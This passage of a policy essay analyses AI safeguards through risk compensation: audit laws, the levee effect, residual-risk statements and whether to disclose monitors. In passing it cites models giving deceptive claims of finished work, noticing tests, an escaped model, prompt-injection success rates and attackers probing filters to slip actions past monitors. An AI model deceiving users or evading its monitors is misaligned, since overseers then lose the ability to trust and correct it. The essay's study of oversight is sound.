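| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission can demand documents | Commission can test models; Code calls for outside testers | Code gives outside testers some protection | Commission can restrict or recall a model | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor gets necessary materials | As needed to check the framework | Developer publishes a redacted report | No, only fines | Audits from 2028 |
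| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to | Report goes to the developer | No | Criteria by 2028, registry by 2029 |
| White House accord | Outside auditor, voluntarily | Up to the companies | Up to the companies | No legal power | Signed September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | From inside the company | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Pledged September 2026 |

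The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if those aren't enough, to test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to fix a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois.

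The EU's Code of Practice lets developers that sign it set their own tiers of acceptable risk, but commits them to having independent outsiders test their most capable models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Both exceptions are understandable, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply. An evaluator who turns down a low fee or a two-week deadline shouldn't count as unavailable.

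The White House accord is much weaker because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Embedded evaluators may be more useful. Earlier that month, according to the news agency ANI, Amodei committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who is there every day can notice a change in permissions long before an annual auditor would. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak in public and can't delay a release has at most two of the four powers.

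Illinois does not require any developer to have an audit before 2028, and California has given itself until the same year to write its criteria for verifiers. Of the powers in the table, only the EU's already allow a regulator to stop a model. Some voluntary review is happening, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that a developer can give an outsider both access and some freedom to disagree. The September announcements do not show that an embedded evaluator or an accord auditor has started work. A developer that wants credit for its pledge should publish the evaluator's name, start date and contract terms.

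### Certification as legal protection

Ball's 2025 proposal would reward developers for accepting outside checks. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorized private body. If the body found that the developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed when a user misused the model could no longer sue the developer for damages. Several such bodies would compete, with safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

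SB 813 as signed doesn't go nearly that far. An earlier draft would have had verifiers certify AI models that met their requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final law, the state recognizes the verifiers, but nobody certifies the models. If someone sues a developer over harm, the developer's audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer gets no immunity, but it can offer the audit as evidence that it was careful.

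Even this could encourage some risk. Suppose the coding agent's company is considering selling to hospitals, which would earn it $2 million a year in profit before any damages. It expects 40 extra harmful actions a year, each doing $100,000 of harm, and thinks courts would make it pay 60 percent of the time. The expected damages of $2.4 million exceed the profit, so it doesn't sell to them. If an audit lowers the chance of paying to 40 percent, the expected damages fall to $1.6 million and the company goes ahead. The hospitals and their patients then suffer $4 million of harm a year and recover less than half of it.

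If the audit had also led the company to fix faults that caused 10 harmful actions a year, the expansion would still add four times as many as the fixes prevented. No one knows how much courts will defer to an audit, so the effect may be small. Full protection of the kind Ball proposes would be a bigger temptation, at least for harm from misuse.

The argument for legal protection is that developers need a reason to invite a verifier in. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework", so a company with something to hide can decline. A legislature that offers protection as an incentive should limit it to the operating scope the verifier examined. An audit of the agent's work for software companies would then be no defense against a lawsuit from a hospital. The protection should also expire after a year and be lost if the developer withheld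 relevant information.

### Too few verifiers, and too close to the companies

ARI says no healthy market for independent verification exists today. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them can usually earn more by building them. Insurers may eventually hire their own inspectors, but they will have to draw from the same small group.

The results from Gujarat are somewhat encouraging, because once the fee covered the cost of the work, more auditors applied to join the new system than the researchers needed. There are also few frontier developers, so ten good teams might be enough for annual audits, although continuous inspection would take many more. Until those teams exist, governments will probably have to hire examiners themselves and pay them well.

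Verifiers also depend on developers for more than fees. They need access to the next model and perhaps computing power to test it, and some would like a job with the developer. AB 1405 bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. Earlier drafts would also have banned auditors from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that ban was a mistake, because an auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has a reason to judge it leniently.

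Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to this because they work alongside the people they evaluate. In Gujarat, auditors with long-standing ties to industry became far more honest when someone other than the client assigned and paid them. This suggests that some psychologists whom Duflo and colleagues cite are too pessimistic in thinking that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. ARI's model for permanent oversight is the Federal Reserve, whose examiners supervise the largest banks continuously but don't work for them. Embedded AI evaluators could likewise answer to an outside body and move to another developer every year or two. Rotation shouldn't be the only protection, since Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reports under the old system.

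### Keeping the models secure

Every person with access to a model is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Developers are right to worry about this, and an auditor who lost a copy of a dangerous model could do more harm than the audit prevented. But most verification doesn't require a copy. The verifier can run tests on the developer's computers, read the logs in a secure room, and take away only its findings. Under SB 813, California must consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend or drop a verifier.

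A developer can also use security as an excuse to refuse access to outside auditors. If thousands of its employees can connect a model to the company's systems, five vetted auditors on the same premises probably wouldn't be an unacceptable danger.

### Auditing the paperwork

An independent, honest audit can still check the wrong thing. ARI distinguishes *compliance*, whether a developer follows its safety framework, from *adequacy*, whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit mainly covers compliance, so a developer with a weak framework can pass every year. The audit also gives developers a reason to promise less, because an auditor could find them breaking any specific commitment they make.

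California has a similar problem because its two laws cover only audits of the internal controls and processes a developer needs to comply with state law. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 would also have counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which might have led auditors to ask how safe the model was. In ARI's blueprint, private verifiers could check compliance, but only the government could judge adequacy. That division seems right, since how much risk the public should bear is a political choice.

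The auditor can still supply the facts for that choice. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the repeat checks measured chimney emissions. For the coding agent, an auditor would similarly count the harmful actions that got through in a year. A company that had widened the agent's permissions would struggle to pass an audit of that number with good paperwork alone.

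## Telling people what risk remains

If a hospital knows how many harmful actions get past the coding agent's monitor, it can work out how many night staff to keep and whether it still needs daily backups. Without that number, it may plan as if the monitor had removed the danger. Geographers have studied the same mistake since the 1940s in towns behind flood defenses.

### Building behind a levee

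In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White wrote, "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." Since 1936 the US government had paid at least half the cost of levees and other flood defenses. White argued that this brought new residents to land that might otherwise have stayed almost empty. Flood forecasts and disaster relief had a similar effect because they made floods less frightening. He also thought that most residents made no special preparations, though he had no national statistics to prove it.

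White and five colleagues published a second study in 1958. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, they found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising even though the country had spent $4 billion on flood protection since 1936. Some developers moved in as soon as the government announced new defenses, before work on them began. White and his colleagues called the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the levees, "one of the major real estate developers in the country".

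Geographers now call this the *levee effect*. People and property accumulate behind a flood defense, which can raise total losses when the defense fails. Suppose a levee cuts a town's yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, and any flood destroys everything in its path.

| | Property exposed | Yearly chance of a flood | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levee | $100 million | 1 in 20 | $5 million |
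| After the levee | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $1 million |
| After some growth | $500 million | 1 in 100 | $5 million |
| After more growth | $800 million | 1 in 100 | $8 million |

The gain is gone once the town has five times as much property, and at $800 million the offset is 175 percent. The averages also don't show that the town used to lose $100 million about once every 20 years and now loses $800 million about once a century. It may have been able to recover from the smaller flood but not from the larger one.

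### Growth that would have come anyway

The levee may not be responsible for all of the $700 million in new property. If the town would have grown to $300 million anyway, its expected loss without the levee would have been $15 million a year. The levee then saves $7 million a year, even with $800 million exposed. It would have saved $12 million if it had attracted no extra building, so that building offsets 42 percent of the benefit. The levee increases expected losses only if the town would otherwise have stayed below $160 million. White's national figures are ambiguous in the same way, because the country would have built more on flood plains after 1936 even without levees.

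Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, dealt with this by comparing changes in home building behind new levees with changes in areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of building by more than 50 percent, and a weaker effect persisted for decades. The resulting offset is probably small. If the town would have added $10 million of property a year without the levee, it would have had $300 million after 20 years, with an expected loss of $15 million a year. The levee would cut that loss to $3 million if building continued at the same rate. Building 50 percent faster would bring the property to $400 million and the expected loss to $4 million, which offsets only about 8 percent of the $12 million a year the levee would otherwise save.

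A national study found a smaller effect on construction. For *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched thousands of US levees with decades of land-use maps. After a levee was built, urban growth sped up by 62 percent on the land behind it and by 29 percent in the surrounding county, so almost half of the acceleration behind the levee may have had other causes. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, a note on the same study, shows that growth slowed in some counties after the levee was built.

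Ding and colleagues also found that the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to legislation that discouraged building on flood plains. The timing fits, since Congress created a national flood insurance program in 1968 and made insurance compulsory for many mortgages in 1973. But builders may also have run out of good sites behind levees by then.

Two other studies give less support to the levee effect. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) followed neighborhoods on either side of levee boundaries for several decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose behind the levees, but population density rose or fell depending on how they set up the analysis. Higher prices don't prove that a flood would destroy more, because part of the price is for the land.

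*Does flood protection affect urban expansion in the coastal flood-prone area* (2022) found that urban land in coastal China grew faster where protection was weak. Between 2000 and 2020, it grew by 9.4 percent a year in counties with defenses built for less than a 50-year flood, and by 6.3 percent in better protected counties. But the weakly protected counties started with very little urban land, so even small additions could produce a high growth rate. About 92 percent of the new urban land was in the better protected counties. The study also can't show what would have happened with different defenses.

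Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 studies of the levee effect and similar responses to other protection. About 70 percent reported conclusive evidence of an effect, and only about 5 percent found it absent or mitigated. Researchers tend to study places where they suspect a problem, so the true share of levees with a serious offset is probably lower. Fusinato and colleagues also point out that 43 percent of the studies looked only at exposure, meaning the people and property in the flood's path. A town that has doubled in size may be no worse off if the new residents raise their houses, buy insurance and know when to leave.

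The levee effect therefore seems to offset some of the protection levees provide, but usually not all of it, so levees can still be well worth building. UC Davis researchers estimated that levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year, though they warned that a failure could do far more long-term damage than having no levee.

### What residents know

In a study published in 2012, Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf surveyed residents of a new housing development behind a levee in Stockton, California. About 70 percent of those who replied had a university degree, but they generally didn't understand that their homes could flood. Nobody had officially warned them. The government does not count land as part of the flood plain if an approved levee protects it against the *100-year flood*, a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year.

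Approval of the levee also ends the requirement to buy flood insurance. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, studied US cities with levees and concluded that levees were associated with a higher value of homes at risk and, because of canceled insurance, greater vulnerability to losses. An insurance bill reminds homeowners of the danger every year, so homeowners who cancel their policies lose that warning as well as their coverage.

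Flood maps can also make people feel safer than they are. ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes a study of more than 2,300 US counties in which as much as 24 percent of all development was within 250 meters of a 100-year flood plain. Someone buying a house just outside the mapped flood plain may think it is safe, although floods can extend past the boundary. AI customers could make the same mistake about a model that scores just below a capability threshold.

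The term "100-year flood" doesn't help either. It means a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, but a house with that yearly risk has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once over a 30-year mortgage. Carmen Keller and colleagues found in 2006 that people saw more danger when given the chance of flooding over 30 years than when given the same risk as a yearly chance.

### Notices compared with limits on building

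Warnings at the time of sale have some effect. In 1998 California began requiring sellers to tell buyers if a house was in a flood zone. Austin Troy and Jeff Romm found that after the law, these houses sold for about 4 percent less than similar houses elsewhere, a discount they hadn't seen before. Miyuki Hino and Marshall Burke found in 2021 that the discount was larger in US states that required disclosure, but that buyers across the country still paid too much for houses on flood plains.

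More specific information seems to work better. In an experiment on about 17.5 million users, the property website Redfin showed a randomly chosen group flood-risk scores for individual homes. As a good warning should, the scores led people who had been looking at the riskiest homes to switch to much safer ones, but made little difference to people already looking at low-risk homes.

But if a flood notice deters one buyer, another may buy the house at a 4 percent discount, and just as many people will be living on the flood plain when the levee fails. A notice reduces the total at risk only if it persuades builders not to build there or residents to prepare.

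Policies that act on building directly have done more. In 1982 Congress ended federal flood insurance and other subsidies for development on certain stretches of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* found that this reduced the density of development there by about 85 percent and lowered flood damage. Density rose by about 20 percent in neighboring areas, so some of the building moved. People could still build in the designated areas at their own expense, and presumably knew it was risky, but losing the subsidy stopped most of them.

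Ordinary local rules also help. US developers have built 844,000 homes on flood plains this century, but Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that they would have built even more there by picking available land at random. This was true in more than three-quarters of the towns and counties studied. Planetizen's *Floodplain Development Largely Concentrated in Gulf Coast States* (2024) lists zoning and permits among the most effective controls. An AI developer can likewise limit an agent's permissions as well as warn customers about them, and should do both where a failure would hurt people who never saw the warning.

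### Who relies on an AI safeguard

Users become more exposed to AI failures when they stop checking answers, and companies do when they dismiss the staff who reviewed an agent's work. A government can increase exposure on a larger scale by relaxing staffing rules for every hospital that uses an approved agent. Hundreds of hospitals may then cut their night staff at once and all depend on the same monitor.

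Suppose the coding agent attempts 100 harmful actions a year, and each one that gets through costs a customer $10,000 because the customer can restore its files from a backup. A monitor that blocks 90 of them cuts the yearly cost from $1 million to $100,000. If the customers then decide that backups are a waste of money and stop keeping them, each harmful action that gets through might cost $200,000, and the yearly cost would rise to $2 million. A developer that counts only harmful actions would miss this increase, because the monitor would still be blocking 90 of them.

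Customers may relax before a safeguard exists, like the builders who moved in when the government announced a levee. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that can't commit to a long-term plan builds a much larger levee system than one that can, which draws three to four times as many people onto the flood plain. People move in because they expect protection, and the government then has to protect them. If a developer promises a better monitor next year, customers may dismiss their reviewers this year and then pressure the developer to release the monitor before it is ready.

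### Do warnings reduce overreliance on AI?

In 2025 Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of warning on 400 people. Participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, then saw advice from a language model and could change their answers. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some got advice that didn't state the answer outright. The warnings made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to follow the model, and a general warning also makes people more suspicious of good advice.

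Information about a particular answer is more useful. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how often a language model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment also published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect ones if they could see sources or if the explanation contradicted itself.

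These experiments lasted minutes, and the participants had little to lose. An engineer who has seen the same warning many times will probably ignore it, so the benefits may fade in real workplaces. Meanwhile, Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that 26 percent of language models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1 percent did in 2025. The models improved over that time, but people may also have started to trust them with more serious questions.

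### What to put in the statement

An honest statement of residual risk should explain what the safeguard doesn't cover, how it fails, how good the tests were, and what happens to the total risk as use grows. For the coding agent it could read like this:

> The monitor checks commands and changes to files, but not emails the agent sends. It missed 50 of the 500 harmful actions we tested it on, so its true miss rate on similar tasks is probably between 8 and 13 percent. It does worse when several harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful one, and we have not tested it on hospital systems. At today's 100,000 tasks a month, we expect about 10 harmful actions a year to get through across all customers, rising to about 100 at a million tasks a month. One of them could delete every record the agent can reach, so you still need backups.

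Developers are most likely to leave out the last paragraph, which matters most for preventing an offset. A customer can't work out the total from a miss rate alone. The instruction about backups also gives people something to do, which a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" does not.

The developer should update the statement when use grows, even if the monitor has not changed. It should also give each customer a figure for that customer's use, as Redfin did for each home.

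### Overstated safety claims

A safety score can improve without the product becoming safer in the way customers assume. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested dozens of models and found that those that did well on tests of general ability often also did well on tests that companies present as measures of safety. One popular test of *alignment*, meaning how well a model does what people want, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among tests of general ability themselves. A company can therefore train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise the improvement as safety progress.

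A higher safety score may still reflect a real benefit, since a more capable model often makes fewer mistakes. But a more capable model may also be more useful to a criminal, and people will trust it with harder work. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report how closely its scores correlate with models' general ability. The statement of residual risk should include that figure.

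*System cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models, have improved in some of these respects. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) covered *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to follow. In tests with especially strong attacks, attackers succeeded about 5 percent of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with ten, and 63 percent of the time with a hundred. Reporting success rates by number of attempts is good practice, because a customer who saw only the 5 percent figure would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months earlier, Anthropic was also frank about the limits of its tests, disclosing that in about 13 percent of test conversations the model had said it might be in a test.

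System cards are less informative about total use. In its GPT-5 card (August 2025), OpenAI reported that deceptive answers, such as claims to have done work the model hadn't done, fell from 4.8 percent of responses with its earlier reasoning model, o3, to 2.1 percent. But if people get 2.3 times as many responses from the new model, they get as many deceptive ones as before. Within days of the release, Sam Altman wrote that the share of paying Plus subscribers who used reasoning models each day had risen from 7 percent to 24 percent, or about 3.4 times. If responses per user stayed the same, the number of deceptive ones rose by about half. Most of the new users had probably been getting answers from weaker models that had their own faults, so they may well have been better off. Readers can't tell from the rate in the card whether they were, but OpenAI could tell from its usage data.

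Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism of the companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay is part of a series from MIRI, a research institute known for warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They examined five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They wanted each one to address the chance that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect one or can't provide an adequate safeguard, and then to estimate the remaining risk. None of the five included an acceptable level of remaining risk or a plan for estimating it.

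Collman and colleagues also edited the companies' sentences to show what was missing. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they inserted "we assess to" before "pose". The added words matter because tests can miss dangerous models, and the missed cases can make up most of the risk. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and tests would detect it nine times out of ten. If they do, the developer adds safeguards that cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The detected cases then contribute 2.7 in 100,000 to the total yearly risk, and the missed cases contribute 3 in 100,000. In this example, a developer that reports only how well its safeguards work leaves out more than half of the risk.

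The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence for this part of the argument, since OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do. The frameworks have changed since the essay, but almost all still lacked a numerical limit on risk when SaferAI graded them. Anthropic's newer risk reports would be a natural place for the missing estimates.

Collman and colleagues predict that honest figures for residual risk would show continued scaling to be reckless. The lack of such figures can't establish that, because a company may not know how to calculate them. But a company that doesn't know its residual risk should say so, and customers should then be slower to remove their own protection.

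### Frightening people away

Frank warnings can put people off something that would protect them. In experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that openly describing a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase willingness. An AI developer that keeps issuing statements will need that trust later, even if frankness puts people off at first.

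Whether a frank statement of the remaining risk helps depends on how people would have behaved without it. The customers in the earlier example who dropped their backups lost $2 million a year. Suppose a frank statement persuades them all to keep backups but scares a tenth of them into running the agent without the monitor. Each year, ten harmful actions then get through at those customers and nine at the others. At $10,000 each, they cost $190,000, far less than $2 million. But if the customers would have kept their backups anyway, the yearly cost without the statement would have been $100,000, so the statement nearly doubled it.

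Comparing the risk with and without a protection should scare fewer people away from using it. Residents of the town behind the levee could learn that it cuts the chance of a flood over 30 years from 79 percent to 26 percent. Anyone who reads that should want to keep both the levee and their insurance. An AI developer can also keep the monitor on for every customer. Customers worried by the remaining risk could then keep backups or give the agent less to do, but they couldn't switch the monitor off.

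## Deciding whether to publicize a safeguard

The company with the coding agent widened the agent's permissions because it knew a monitor was checking each action. If the agent's developer had run the monitor without telling anyone, the company might have kept the agent on test copies, and nothing would have offset the safety gain. A developer could therefore try to preserve a safety gain by not disclosing the safeguard.

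This relies on the hypothesis that people compensate only for protection they notice. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes Klebelsberg's version, which distinguishes real safety from the feeling of safety. In his model, roads get safer when real safety improves more than the feeling does, and more dangerous when the feeling improves more. For example, clearing the view at a junction can cause accidents if drivers then speed through it.

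### Hedlund's four conditions

In his 2000 lecture, Hedlund gave four conditions for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. In Vrolix's summary, they amount to these questions:

1. Is the measure visible? People are unlikely to compensate for something they don't easily notice.
2. Does it affect me? It might make a task easier or more awkward, or make me feel safer.
3. Do I have a reason to change my behavior?
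4. Am I free to change it?

All four conditions hold at the software company. The engineers see the monitor block actions and have fewer accidents to clean up. They want to spend less time reading approvals, and nobody stops them from widening the agent's permissions. Keeping the monitor secret removes the first condition. An enforced operating scope removes much of the fourth, even if everyone knows about the monitor. Bjoernskau similarly argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers need both a motive and some way to act on it.

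Elvik adds that people respond more to a safety measure if they were already being careful about the danger it reduces. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when someone widens it. Similarly, a developer that has withheld a model because of a danger is more likely to release it once a safeguard reduces that danger.

### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. According to *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* in Issues in Science and Technology, a German engineer predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car in Germany would cut accidents involving injury or heavy damage by 10 to 15 percent.

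Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned drivers in a Munich taxi fleet to otherwise identical taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, as described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix reports that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and caused more near-collisions. In a further year of data, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have been especially useful.

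Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers chose the better brakes. But the trial can't show whether drivers would have behaved differently if they hadn't known about the brakes. It may also have missed a modest benefit, since a trial needs roughly 1,500 accidents in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction.

In a 1997 study, Sagberg and colleagues compared anti-lock brakes with airbags, which drivers can't feel in normal use. They filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and surveyed the drivers on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and those without followed 2.8 seconds behind, a difference of about 13 meters at 80 kilometers an hour. The researchers found no difference in speed, perhaps because traffic was heavy. They concluded that drivers compensate more for anti-lock brakes than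 for airbags.

The Oslo study did not assign taxis at random, so drivers who like to follow closely may have picked cars with better brakes. The researchers adjusted for the drivers' backgrounds, but only for what they had recorded. The two features also differ in both how noticeable they are and what they do. Anti-lock brakes help prevent accidents, while airbags make accidents less harmful, and either difference could explain the result. Formula One drivers, by contrast, seem to have responded more to protection in a crash, so it is hard to predict whether a monitor or a set of backups would lose more of its benefit to riskier behavior.

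Some insurance data suggest that people compensate for airbags too. Hoffer and Millner looked at 21 car models in which driver airbags became standard. Relative to other cars, injury claims became more frequent for 16 of the models and collision claims for 18. Buyers couldn't feel the airbags but could have learned about them from the salesperson. However, the new models may have attracted different buyers, and a later study found an increase in only two of four year-to-year comparisons.

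### Knowing about a feature and feeling it work

In a test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford, 40 people drove with anti-lock brakes after hearing about their benefits, and 40 drove with standard brakes. Half of each group also practiced hard braking. The drivers who had practiced with anti-lock brakes drove faster. According to Issues in Science and Technology, their higher speed meant they needed as much distance for an emergency stop on a wet surface as drivers with standard brakes, so the faster driving fully offset the brakes' advantage.

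Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) ran a more realistic test for the US road safety agency, reported in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*. They lent cars to 12 commuters for two months. The anti-lock brakes worked for one month, and the researchers disabled them for the other by removing a fuse. Drivers were told which brakes they had, but only as one item on a list of features that also included power windows. They averaged about 66.5 miles an hour in both months on the stretches of road the researchers compared. They also left slightly longer gaps with anti-lock brakes, though the sensors recorded average gaps for only half of the drivers.

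Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a small response, but the method did detect large differences. The younger drivers drove 60 percent of their miles at least 5 miles an hour over the limit, compared with 16 percent for the older drivers. The anti-lock brakes activated only 17 times during the study, mostly on bumps and rough surfaces, so the drivers rarely felt them work. Mentioning a safeguard in a list seems to change behavior less than explaining it and then providing half an hour of practice.

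Experiments with seat belts suggest that people also respond to the change in protection. Streff and Geller had people drive go-carts, and those who started without a belt sped up after they put one on. In the Netherlands, Janssen found that drivers who didn't normally wear belts went faster when he made them wear one. But not everyone who notices a measure compensates for it. When Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory, belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent, and researchers found no increase in risky driving compared with Nova Scotia, which had no such law.

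Anti-lock brakes may have helped less than expected partly because drivers used them badly, not just because they took more risks. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they understood the system. It suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use the brakes. In another US test, 69 percent of drivers facing a sudden obstacle on a dry track didn't press the pedal hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes or lock the wheels. An AI safeguard can also help less than expected because people use it badly, and hiding it would make that problem worse.

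The hypothesis that people take less risk when they don't know about a safeguard is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and there appears to be no direct evidence about AI developers or their customers. A developer could test this on its customers by running the same monitor for all of them, demonstrating the monitor to a random half, and comparing the permissions that the two groups give the agent.

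### Customers and the developer's managers

Hiding the monitor from customers would probably work only for a while. They would see ten accidents a year instead of 100 and conclude that the agent was careful. They might then widen its permissions anyway, or move it to a system without the monitor, not knowing that they relied on it. After such a move, all 100 harmful actions would get through. Customers would also be angry to discover that a hidden program had been reading their agent's work, and privacy law may require the developer to tell them.

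A safeguard can rarely be kept secret from the developer. Trammell notes that an idea for making AI safer normally has no effect until the developer knows about and adopts it. A safety team could try to hide a second monitoring system from the managers who decide on releases, but someone would have to approve the extra computing power. If the managers found out, they would have good reason to doubt the team's other reports.

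The main exceptions are protections that AI developers don't run themselves. A company that sells synthetic DNA could screen its orders more strictly without telling any AI developer. A criminal who got help from a model would then find it harder to make a pathogen, and developers who didn't know about the screening wouldn't respond to it by releasing a more dangerous model. The drawback is that developers wouldn't know to report suspicious users to the DNA company.

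Publicity is clearly useful when people think a safeguard works better than it does. One commenter on Trammell's notes suggested telling people whenever a project has reduced risk by much less than they believe. If a developer's monitor caught 90 percent of harmful actions in tests but catches only 60 percent in real use, the developer should make sure its release managers know.

### Competitors and regulators

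If a developer keeps a safeguard secret, its rivals can't copy it. Suppose five developers each have an agent that attempts 100 harmful actions a year, and one developer invents a monitor that catches 90 percent of these actions.

| | Inventor's agent | Four rivals' agents | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret monitor, nobody takes more risk | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| Shared monitor, attempts rise fivefold | 50 | 200 | 250 |
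| Shared monitor, attempts rise tenfold | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Secrecy fully protects the inventor's own gain, but sharing is still better unless attempts rise more than about eightfold. In a close race, a response that large is possible, so the developers should agree on limits to the agents' use before they share the monitor. A company may also present a commercial reason for secrecy as a safety reason, so it should have to explain why its rivals would respond so strongly.

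Developers have little reason to hide a safeguard from regulators. Regulators might relax other rules too much when they hear about it, but they can't test a safeguard they don't know about or notice when the developer switches it off. Developers should therefore give them the full details, including how the safeguard fails. Regulators also need to protect those details, because a leak could help attackers.

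### Keeping details from attackers

Attackers who learn about a safeguard look for a way around it rather than becoming careless. A developer therefore has good reason to withhold the exact phrases that trigger a filter, the score at which a monitor blocks an action, and any unfixed weakness. Developers also train models on public text, so a future agent could learn from a published description how to get an action past its own monitor.

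Cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that an enemy will eventually learn how a system works, so they try to design systems that stay secure as long as the key is secret. Many AI filters don't stay secure once attackers know how they work, and attackers can learn about them by sending requests and seeing which ones are blocked. Secrecy therefore mostly delays attackers. The delay is more useful if the developer uses it to watch for repeated probing, close the accounts involved and fix the weaknesses that the probing exposed.

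Secrecy also hides a safeguard from people who would report its flaws instead of exploiting them. A developer can get some of their help by paying outside testers under a confidentiality agreement and giving independent verifiers the full design. The developer can keep the design secret and still give customers a full statement of residual risk.

### Saying that a safeguard exists but not where

LoJack, a radio transmitter that police use to find stolen cars, shows how partial disclosure can work. Thieves know that some cars have one but can't tell which, because owners hide it and put no sticker on the window. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in 1998 that car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was available, and that most of the benefit went to people who hadn't bought it. A visible steering-wheel lock, by contrast, may lead thieves to steal a different car.

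An AI developer could do something similar with a safeguard that costs too much to use everywhere, such as having experts read an agent's logs. It could announce that experts read the logs of a random 5 percent of accounts each week, without saying which. Any account an attacker used might then be checked, but an honest customer would still need its own reviewers, because the experts probably wouldn't be reading its logs. This wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only one attempt and doesn't mind losing the account.

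The brake experiments suggest that when a safeguard covers everyone, the developer should describe it plainly and not promote it. The developer could list the monitor in its statement of residual risk but skip the sales demonstration in which the monitor stops an agent from deleting a database. If the product shows blocked actions, it should also show how many harmful actions the agent attempted, so that customers see the danger as well as the protection.

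### Leaving a safeguard out of the calculation

A developer can also publicize a safeguard but not count it when deciding how much use to allow. If the coding agent's company sets a limit of 20 harmful actions a year and its monitor catches 90 percent of attempts, it can allow 200 attempts a year. Suppose it adds a second monitor that stops half of the attempts the first one misses.

| Rule | Attempts allowed | Get through if both work | Get through if the second fails |
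|---|---|---|---|
| Count both monitors | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| Count only the first | 200 | 10 | 20 |

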